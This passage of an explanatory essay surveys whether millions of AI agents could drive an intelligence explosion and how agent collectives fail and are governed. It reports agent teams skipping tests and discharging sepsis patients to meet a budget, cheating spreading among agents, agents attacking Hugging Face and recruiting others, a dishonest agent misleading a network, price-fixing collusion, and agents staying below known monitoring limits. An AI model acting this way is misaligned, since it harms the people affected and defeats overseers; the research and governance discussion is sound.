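The number of agents needed is 300,000 if λ is 1, about 650,000 if it is 0.75, 3 million if it is 0.5 and 3 billion if it is 0.2. A laboratory that starts with 1,000 instances and runs ten times as many each year would reach 3 million in about three and a half years and 3 billion in six and a half. A low λ would delay superintelligence by a few years but not prevent it, as long as computing power kept growing and the formula held for such large groups. Both conditions are doubtful, and so is the assumption that the agents are as good as the experts.

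### Naam's case against numbers

Naam thinks the formula overestimates the gains even for the groups that researchers have measured. He compares the gains of real groups at the scale of 100 agents with those assumed in explosion models, then extrapolates both to a billion agents. The measured gains are much lower at 100 agents, and the gap grows to orders of magnitude at a billion.

Naam thinks that a team's performance on hard problems grows at best logarithmically with its size. Suppose each tenfold increase in agents adds five points to a group's score on a set of hard problems. A hundred agents then score ten points more than one agent. A billion agents score 45 points more than one, but the last five of those points require 900 million extra agents.

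Part of the difference, however, comes from measuring different things. Explosion models describe how fast research moves, while Naam's measured curves describe how many hard problems a group can solve, and a test score can't rise a billionfold. Extending a curve from 100 agents to a billion also goes ten million times beyond the data. Naam acknowledges that there is less experimental data than he would like and that the returns may change.

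Naam also gives evidence closer to real research. At OpenAI, token use per researcher rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose only 1.6-fold. If experiments grew as a power of tokens, the exponent would be about 0.1. But experiments need computing power of their own, and researchers may spend tokens on choosing better experiments, so this exponent probably understates what the extra tokens achieved.

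The formula that Bertalanič and Fortuna fitted to groups of up to 30 copies gives similarly low numbers when we extend it to larger groups. In their mathematics results, the effective number of independent copies grows with group size without a fixed ceiling, but so slowly that a million copies would be worth about 73 independent ones, and a billion about 400. These figures measure how much independent evidence the copies' answers provide when they all attempt the same question, so we can infer little from them about copies that divide up the work.

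### When progress feeds on itself

Naam is arguing more broadly against the idea that AI agents doing AI research will improve AI ever faster. In this feedback loop, better software lets the same computers run more agents, which then improve the software again. The loop speeds up if the number of agents grows fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of the research.

Suppose each doubling of software efficiency doubles the number of agents, and each doubling takes 30% more research than the one before. The time a doubling takes then changes each round by a factor of

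1.3 / 2^λ

Progress accelerates if λ is above about 0.38 and slows down if it is below. At a λ of 0.5, each doubling takes 8% less time than the last, while at 0.2 each takes 13% longer.

If research output grows only logarithmically with the number of agents, software progress always slows eventually. Suppose one agent produces one unit of research and each doubling of the workforce adds another unit. Software doublings get faster for the first few rounds and then slower. After 20 rounds there are a million times as many agents, but the next doubling takes nine times as long as the first.

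Researchers disagree about how strong the real loop is. Chan and colleagues measure the returns to research effort as r, and progress accelerates when r is above 1. They cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed that high after AI took over all the research, and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates the return from making AI researchers cheaper to run at 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). An intelligence explosion occurred in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

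These estimates use data from a period when the research workforce grew much more gradually than a population of AI agents could, so they are weak evidence about how much the ten-millionth researcher would add.

### Limits that numbers can't remove

Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, objects to the formula L^λ itself in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Yet the formula implies that, with any λ above zero, enough researchers can make technology advance as fast as we like.

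Trammell therefore adds what he calls parallelisation technology, which is whatever lets people or agents divide work, coordinate it and combine the results. At any moment it limits how many researchers can be useful. An accurate simulator of the factory would raise the limit by letting engineers test many changes at once. Copies of a model might raise it a lot, since they can start with identical contexts and share code and experiment logs immediately. But Trammell expects this to be a one-time jump. After that, more agents help only as fast as the methods for using them improve. If that happens quickly enough, an explosion goes ahead as in the standard models; otherwise it takes longer or doesn't happen.

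Agents may also be unable to do some of the work at all. Tadepalli points out that in the usual models, some number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can. Even with unlimited AI labour, total output can't exceed

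L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here L is what the human researchers would produce alone, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how easily one task can make up for another. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for σ, unlimited copies of a model that can do half the tasks raise output less than sixfold. If the model can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370-fold. A smarter model that can do more of the tasks therefore raises the limit, which extra copies can't do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly describes a strong interaction between how capable models are and how much computing power is used to run them.

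This limit applies if agents stall at human level on most tasks. It disappears if they reach human level on every research task, leaving only coordination and physical resources, such as computing power for experiments, to hold the group back. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu estimated whether extra researchers can make up for scarce computing power, and two versions of their model gave opposite answers. In one, they largely can. In the other, experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models, and extra researchers achieve almost nothing without more computing power.

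### Is intelligence social to begin with?

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, argue that human intelligence is already a property of groups, and they reject the contrast between one clever mind and many ordinary ones. On their account, earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds rather than from better brains. Language let knowledge build up over generations without anyone having to rediscover it all. Writing and bureaucracy let institutions plan further ahead than any of their members. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their role in the economy, so Evans and colleagues consider the system more intelligent than the scribe.

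Evans and colleagues also see this inside single AI models. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out long chains of thought before they answer, and they report that these often read like a debate between different perspectives that question and check one another, which they call a "society of thought". When researchers prompted or strengthened this conversational style, accuracy on hard problems rose, which suggests that the debate helps. The conversations also became more common when developers rewarded the models only for accuracy.

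This is good evidence that arguing with oneself improves reasoning, but it doesn't favour groups of agents over single ones, because the debate takes place within one agent and one context window. If a model can supply its own critics, an operator has less reason to pay for separate ones, which may help explain why debates between copies have added so little on short questions. The imagined critics also run on the same weights, so they probably share the model's blind spots.

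The historical argument, which resembles Brown's comparison with the Stone Age, is stronger, but it supports organising agents more than adding them. Evans and colleagues want developers to put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents, with defined roles like those of judge and jury in a courtroom. They mention Moltbook as an early glimpse of a society of agents, but its two million members mostly ignored one another. *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026), a friendly reply by Petter Holme, adds that groups can be collectively stupid.

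Naam could accept much of this. He doubts that adding agents will achieve much without breakthroughs in how they divide problems, but better institutions might be such a breakthrough. In Trammell's terms, courts, markets and writing are parallelisation technology. The remaining disagreement is about how much improvement is possible. Naam suspects that the structure of machine-learning problems may limit how far agents can split them, in which case no institution would help much.

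### Can specialisation pay for itself?

Genewein and colleagues use the term "cooperative self-improvement" for a way that a group can improve even if its members do not. Agents specialise, which lets the group do the same work with fewer resources. The group uses the freed resources to run more agents, which can specialise further, and so on. They compare this with human history, arguing that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food, however many books he had.

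Gains from specialisation compound only if a group of agents keeps finding new ways to specialise. Suppose specialisation cuts the group's costs by 10%, and the group spends the savings on more agents of the same kind, so it can do 11% more work. If it finds another 10% saving in every round, it does about eight times as much work after 20 rounds. But if each round saves only half as much as the one before, the total gain levels off at about 23%.

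Copies of one model may not keep gaining from specialisation. People specialise partly because learning a trade takes years, whereas a general model can take on a new role as soon as it reads new instructions. Genewein and colleagues don't know whether specialisation will ever matter as much to groups of agents as parallel work does now. Cursor's swarm saved money by dividing the labour so that cheaper models did most of the coding, but nobody has shown such savings compounding over many rounds. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* instead predicts more loss and repetition as developers add agents and computing power.

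### Discovering new concepts

Finding a new concept is perhaps the hardest test for a large group of ordinary agents. Genewein and colleagues discuss an "abstraction barrier", a hypothesis from their co-author Alexander Lerchner. Current models learn mostly from what people have written, so they inherit human concepts and can recombine them, but they may be unable to form new ones from raw observations.

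In one thought experiment, a model is trained on as much text as today's models, but the text includes only the science known before Newton. Those who proposed it think the model would be highly unlikely to reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

If one agent has no chance of forming a concept, a million separate agents have none either. Genewein and colleagues suggest that large groups could still go far beyond a single human-level agent, presumably by making better use of existing concepts. But they say "true ASI" would need to discover concepts. Their standard covers virtually all tasks, and 30,000 human experts would sometimes form new concepts over ten years, so a group of agents that never formed any would seem to fall short.

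Proponents of the social view have a good reply to the thought experiment: no person in 1600 could have reasoned their way to general relativity either. Humanity developed the theory by recording partial ideas, building instruments and correcting one another's mistakes over three centuries. A society of agents might do the same if its members can form even small new concepts and pass them on.

Such a society would still have to test its ideas against the world. More agents can run more experiments at once if they have the equipment, but they can't make a chemical reaction finish sooner. An experiment that depends on an earlier result also has to wait for it. Genewein and colleagues think this could limit progress to the speed of empirical science.

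Copies also tend to pursue the same ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, because all hundred would have shared Einstein's biases. He says AI teams are much less varied than human ones today, but expects further training to eventually make them more varied.

### Problems with answers that are cheap to check

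Numbers are a much better substitute for ability when a group can recognise success. How good a substitute depends on whether it can also recognise progress along the way. Suppose a proof needs five separate insights. A weaker model has a 1% chance of finding each one, and a stronger model has a 10% chance. The average number of attempts needed is:

| What the group can check | Weaker model | Stronger model |
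|---|---|---|
| Only a complete proof | 10 billion | 100,000 |
| Each insight | 500 | 50 |

If the agents can check only complete proofs, replacing one copy of the stronger model takes 100,000 copies of the weaker one. If they can check each insight and share it, ten copies are enough. Cooperation helps because an agent looking for the third insight can start from the two that others have found.

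Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) describes an extreme case of dividing work into small steps. Single reasoning models had failed completely at Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, when the stack had more than about eight disks. Cognizant's system gives each agent a single step, has several agents vote on each step, and accepts an answer once it leads by a fixed number of votes. The system completed a task of more than a million steps without an error.

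Voting can make agents more reliable over long tasks. An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step will probably make a mistake within the first hundred steps. But if each step has two possible answers, the agents' errors are independent, and they vote until one answer leads by four, the wrong answer wins only about once in 96 million steps. A million steps then have about a 1% chance of containing any error. This improves reliability but doesn't help with discovery, because voting can't correct a step that most agents get wrong.

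Adding agents helps little if the number of possibilities grows too fast, even when each one is quick to check. Suppose a puzzle consists of yes-or-no choices, and a program can check any combination instantly. Each extra choice doubles the number of combinations, so a million agents trying them all can handle only about 20 more choices than one agent in the same time, and a billion agents only about 30 more. A better method can help far more. If it needs only the square root of the number of tries, an agent that could handle 40 choices can handle 80, while a billion agents trying every combination could handle only about 70.

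AI research falls between mathematical proofs and physical science in how quickly ideas can be tested. Chan and colleagues note that agents can quickly test many changes to their own software. But a full training run can take three months or more, and small experiments may not show what will work in the largest models. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed time. This would separate the effect of adding agents from the effect of ideas getting harder to find. NanoGPT is quick and cheap to train, so large groups would probably do better on this test than on research that depends on full-scale training runs.

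## What goes wrong in large groups of agents, and can they be steered?

Estimates of what millions of agents could achieve usually assume that the agents will do what people want. Developers mostly train and test a model as a single agent working with a single user, checking, for example, that it is honest and refuses harmful requests. A model that passes can still contribute to harm in a team, because some harms are no agent's job to prevent. For example, eight agents may each write a sound part of a medical program that sends sick patients home once the parts are assembled, an error that people can notice only by running the whole program.

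Adding agents can make a task less likely to get done. Suppose an agent working alone has a 90% chance of testing the finished program. In a team of nine, each agent expects someone else to test it, so each has only a 10% chance of doing it. The chance that at least one agent tests the program is 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%.

### Diffusion of responsibility

Shen, Zhu and colleagues, in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, warned that teams of well-trained agents can accomplish more than a single agent can and still misbehave as a group. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), including several of the same researchers, then looked for the cause in *Aligning AI Teams* by giving single agents and teams tasks whose safety and business goals could not both be met.

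In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 27 of them costs at least

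(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient

A program that keeps to the budget can treat at most 14 patients, so it misses at least half of the cases.

In each team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders, who couldn't message one another. All nine were copies of one Anthropic model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, about 5 for Opus 4.1, and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

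More capable models seem to make worse teams on this task, but a second task showed no such pattern. In the second task, agents built a news recommender that had to attract views without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. An operator therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

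The researchers had another model read the agents' records. Teams tested the complete sepsis program less often than single agents did, so they found fewer of its failures. When team members did see a failure, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to someone else. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and have long studied it in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency.

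The table shows how much larger a share of the sepsis cases each arrangement caught than the basic team did, averaged over the five models. The last column shows how much of that gain remained after adjusting for whether anyone had tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Gain over the basic team (points) | Gain that remained (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
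| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with a safety lead and a safety document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

Those three behaviours account for 84% of the single agent's advantage. This is a statistical association, since the researchers didn't randomly assign teams to test their programs. On the recommendation task, the same behaviours consistently helped explain the gap only for Opus 4.7.

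The safety lead was one of the eight coders, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file, so one agent had both a reason to look for problems and the power to fix them. The safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, also helped. It seems to have made each coder more cautious, though it didn't lead to more testing. Using both was the most reliable remedy, but on the recommendation task it closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6.

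Several other remedies were unreliable. Srinivasan and colleagues tried having coders review one another's work, having the manager or separate reviewers do it, and telling reviewers to look for safety problems. They also told every coder to take personal responsibility for safety, which probably failed because each coder could still expect another to act. The group chat helped somewhat with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, but its average gain could be due to chance.

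The researchers also asked teams of 11 or 12 agents to write consulting proposals, some for unethical projects such as evading sanctions. Teams using Opus 4.1 wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent did, but adding an independent ethics lead made the teams' proposals more ethical than the single agent's. Most of the newer models showed a smaller difference between teams and single agents even without an ethics lead.

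Although a team that keeps to its budget is obeying one of its two instructions, the sepsis teams often didn't test the program, so they can't have weighed the deaths against the savings. Developers can't simply train agents to step in whenever something looks wrong, because agents that exceed their instructions cause other kinds of harm. Naming a safety lead avoids this by giving only one agent permission to step in.

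### How misconduct and cooperation spread

Agents in a group also respond to how the others behave. In September 2026, Paglieri and colleagues described a simulated research conference in which cheating spread among the AI agents and other agents objected and organised a boycott of the cheats, all without any person stepping in. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also recruited others, but to join an attempt to cheat.

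Good behaviour might spread from a few agents too. *You Only Align Once* (2026) describes how to train "seed agents" that are meant to make the rest of a team more cooperative. The training examples came from 10,000 simulated games in which the group does best if everyone cooperates, but individual players can gain by exploiting others. The researchers kept only examples in which the agent cooperated, whatever its opponents did, and argued for cooperation on principle. They wanted the seed agents to learn to persuade as well as cooperate.

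If this works, an operator could make a large group more cooperative by retraining only a few of its members. But a persuasive agent might also be able to make a group dishonest in the same way.

### Persuasion and false reports

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, studied how far one dishonest agent can mislead a group. They used a model from social science in which each agent updates its opinion every round:

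new opinion = γ × first opinion + (1 − γ) × [α × current opinion + (1 − α) × average opinion of its neighbours]

An agent's opinion is a set of probabilities for the possible answers. γ is how strongly the agent holds on to its first opinion, and α is how slowly it responds to others.

If γ is zero for everyone except one agent that never changes its mind, the group ends up agreeing with that agent. If the others hear only from that agent and α is 0.5, the difference between their opinions and its opinion halves every round, so after ten rounds less than 0.1% of the original difference is left.

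Agents that hold on to their first opinions can resist an attacker, but how well depends on who talks to whom. Suppose an ordinary agent's settled opinion is 40% its first opinion and 60% the average of its neighbours' opinions. The first two columns of figures below show the attacker's share of the group's final average opinion.

| Attacker's position | Share of the final opinion, 6 agents | Share of the final opinion, 100 agents | Attack success in experiments, 6 agents |
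|---|---|---|---|
| At the centre, with everyone else linked only to it | 67% | 60% | 65% |
| In a group where everyone is linked | 36% | 2.5% | 33% |
| At the edge, linked only to an honest centre | 26% | 1.6% | 24% |

The last column comes from experiments with six language models. The researchers gave one agent a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, told it to defend that answer for ten rounds, and measured how often other agents abandoned a correct answer. This rate is a different quantity from the calculated shares, so the close match is partly luck, but the three positions are in the order that the theory predicts. The theoretical model also predicted the last three rounds of discussion fairly well from the earlier ones.

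These results show a risk of steering large groups centrally. An ordinary member has little influence, but a faulty or compromised orchestrator can mislead every agent, whatever the group's size. Size also gives little protection against an attacker that is an ordinary member but gets more attention than the others. If every agent in a fully linked group gives the attacker a fifth of its attention, the attacker's share stays at about 23% even in an infinitely large group.

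This may explain an apparent conflict with *When collaboration fails* (2026), which found that adding agents, rounds of debate, or simple warnings in the prompt did not reliably stop a persuasive attacker. Letting the attacker choose the best of several arguments, or look up supporting documents, could make flawed arguments more convincing.

More stubborn agents are harder to mislead, but they also find it harder to agree, like the rival camps in the Flag Game. Abedini and colleagues therefore propose adjusting how much agents trust each other. The system's owner regularly gives the agents questions with known answers, and agents that do badly lose influence over the others. The researchers report that this worked even against attackers that adapted their strategy. The method requires an owner who knows some of the answers, which is a problem for groups working on questions nobody has solved.

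False beliefs can spread without an attacker. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes how a small mistake can become a false consensus whose origin is hard to trace. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had large populations of agents recommend unfamiliar songs. When agents could see how many recommendations each song already had, some songs became extremely popular, and their popularity depended less and less on their appeal. The agents followed the crowd far more than people generally do and were worse at correcting themselves. An operator could reduce herding by having agents record a judgement before they see any others.

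### Bureaucracy

The Minecraft colony that spent 11 minutes choosing a "sole fertilizer operator" coordinated too much. Its 50 agents sent about 5,900 messages in three hours, or one per agent every minute and a half, according to Berliner Zeitung's *50 KIs sollten eine Zivilisation gründen*.

An agent called Ada ended up in charge of the colony without being elected. Of the 49 other agents, 46 wrote to Ada first because Ada's name was at the top of the alphabetical directory. This put Ada at the centre of the network, where a bad agent does the most damage.

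After 22 deaths in the first 20 minutes, Ada told the agents to wait in lit shelters until they received a short task. They stayed cautious from then on, and some asked permission before removing grass. When Ada threw a roast chicken to a hungry agent and another agent ate it, the colony held an inquiry and banned throwing food. The word "throw" appeared in seven messages before the incident and in 125 afterwards, 85 of which were warnings.

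This was one run with one model, GPT-6.1 Sol, so it is only an anecdote. But according to Tom's Hardware, the researchers described something similar in their programming agents. The run also shows a drawback of safety measures. Each of the colony's rules responded to a real problem, but together they left little time for building a civilisation.

### Rules for a society of agents

A safety lead can oversee nine agents, but probably not a million agents that belong to different companies. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues propose controlling the market in which such agents would trade. Their proposal is meant for patchwork AGI, where general intelligence emerges from a network of narrower agents. It has four layers: market design, minimum standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation.

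Each layer is meant to catch dangerous events that the others miss. If each misses one dangerous event in ten, and their failures are independent, all four miss only one in 10,000. But if they all miss the same events, four layers are no better than one. Using copies of one model as both workers and monitors would make shared failures more likely.

Several of the market rules put a price on harm:

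- **Fees for pollution.** An agent that fills a shared database with repetitive text makes it worse for everyone. The system would charge more for an entry that is 95% redundant than for one with new, verifiable information.
- **Small taxes on messages and trades.** These would discourage agents from flooding others with offers or requests because each one costs almost nothing.
- **Bonds.** An agent would deposit money before taking on a high-stakes job and lose it for malicious or negligent work. If cheating gains $100 and the overseer catches one cheat in four, a bond of more than $400 makes cheating unprofitable on average.
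- **Safety certificates.** Safety checks cost computing power and time, so careful agents could lose business to careless ones. A trusted certificate would let them charge more.

Circuit breakers, like those stock exchanges use to halt trading in a crash, would slow or stop the agents when something abnormal happens. Possible triggers include a jump in the number of transactions, one group taking over a scarce resource, or agents creating new tools unusually fast. The response could range from limiting a few agents to pausing all non-essential activity until someone has identified the problem. The triggers would have to be secret, because capable agents might learn to stay just below a known limit.

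Similar controls would guard against a sudden rise in the group's abilities. Monitors would look for clusters of agents that work together unusually closely and start solving much harder problems. The system could then cap their computing power or cut their links to other parts of the market.

Circuit breakers suit fast, visible failures such as a market crash. They probably would not have tripped when the sepsis teams failed, because the problem was a test that nobody ran. A group that slowly adopts a false belief may not trip them either. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures still need development, and report no experiment testing the plan as a whole.

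Agents could also help enforce the rules. The boycott at the simulated conference suggests that some will object to misconduct unprompted, but a boycott works only if enough others join. An institution could let agents report misconduct, investigate their reports, and impose penalties that don't depend on how popular the accused is. It would also need to punish false reports, or a persuasive agent could use it against honest agents. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* introduces CoopEval, a framework for comparing mechanisms that sustain cooperation among language models.

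### Training for cooperation

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that rules added afterwards will not be enough if developers train agents as though each were alone in the world. The usual training methods treat the world as a source of feedback that doesn't change in response to the agent, but it does change once many people use the agent. For example, an agent may learn from past traffic that a back road is quickest. If a million drivers follow its advice, the back road jams, and what the agent learned is no longer true.

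Practising a fixed set of cooperative tasks doesn't solve this, because the other parties also keep adapting. Trivedi and colleagues want developers to test agents with partners and rivals that learn, to design institutions alongside the agents, and to preserve people's ability to make their own choices.

This is an argument, not an experimental result, but some evidence supports it. VentureBeat's *Google finds that AI agents learn to cooperate* describes experiments in which agents learned to cooperate by training with a varied pool of others. They did better when they had no information about the other agents and had to learn how to respond by trial and error. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, some models withheld help they could have given at no loss to themselves, which also suggests that cooperation doesn't come automatically with ability.

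But cooperation among agents isn't always good for people. Firms that fix prices are cooperating, and Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high without communicating with each other. The agents in the Hugging Face incident may have worked together so readily because OpenAI had trained its models in groups. Developers who train agents to cooperate therefore also have to teach them when to refuse to cooperate and whom to tell about it.

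### Is a divided system safer?

*Distributional AGI Safety* suggests that a group of agents could be easier to govern than a single superintelligent mind. Much of a single model's reasoning happens inside a network that researchers only partly understand, whereas agents working together have to send messages, make payments and share files. Overseers can record, limit or stop these exchanges. They can also deny any one agent the access it would need to do great harm alone.

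The same paper warns of the "problem of many hands", in which many agents contribute to an outcome and it is hard to say which of them is responsible. Anita Srinivasan (2026), in a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that emerging liability rules assume a single agent. In practice, one company's agent may pass parts of a job to agents that other companies built.

The volume of messages also limits how useful it is to be able to read them. The agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run sent 2.7 million messages in a few days. A person who read one every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need more than two and a half years to read them all. Overseers would have to rely on other AI systems, which may share the agents' blind spots.

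An overseer who read every message between agents could still miss important changes in their opinions. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) describes 4,400 simulations in which one or two agents tried to change the opinions of others in networks of 18 to 42 agents. After each round, the researchers measured every agent's opinion from the probabilities it gave to seven possible answers. Agents often changed their opinions without saying so in their messages, and some that hadn't been told to persuade anyone passed the influence on. Regularly questioning the agents, as the researchers did, would reveal more than reading their messages alone.

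Splitting a dangerous job among several agents also provides less protection when the agents are alike. It helps if some of them would refuse or raise the alarm, but ten copies of one model may all make the same decision, or each may see too little of the job to recognise the danger.

In the best direct comparison, by Srinivasan and colleagues, ordinary teams of agents were usually less safe than one agent, and the best-organised teams mostly only matched it. This doesn't support the idea that dividing a system into several agents makes it safer by itself. The teams were small and used models from only one company, so the results may not hold for a network of millions.

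How well a collective can be steered probably depends largely on who runs it. A firm that operates all of its agents can keep complete records, appoint a safety lead and shut the whole group down, and a court can hold the firm liable as it would for its employees' mistakes. In an open market, no participant can do all of this. Tomašev and colleagues propose registering every agent under a verified legal owner and giving independent overseers the power to intervene. That requires some central authority, and they warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, might capture it and use its controls against everyone else.
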